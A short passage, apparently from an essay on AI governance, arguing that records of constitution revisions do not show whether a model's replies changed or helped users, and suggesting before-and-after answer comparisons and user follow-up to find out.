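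Even these records don't show whether a change helped users. A new sentence in a constitution may not alter what the model says, and an altered reply may not help the person who reads it. Companies could show whether the replies changed by publishing a model's answers to the same requests before and after a revision. To learn whether the new replies helped, someone would have to ask users how things turned out.
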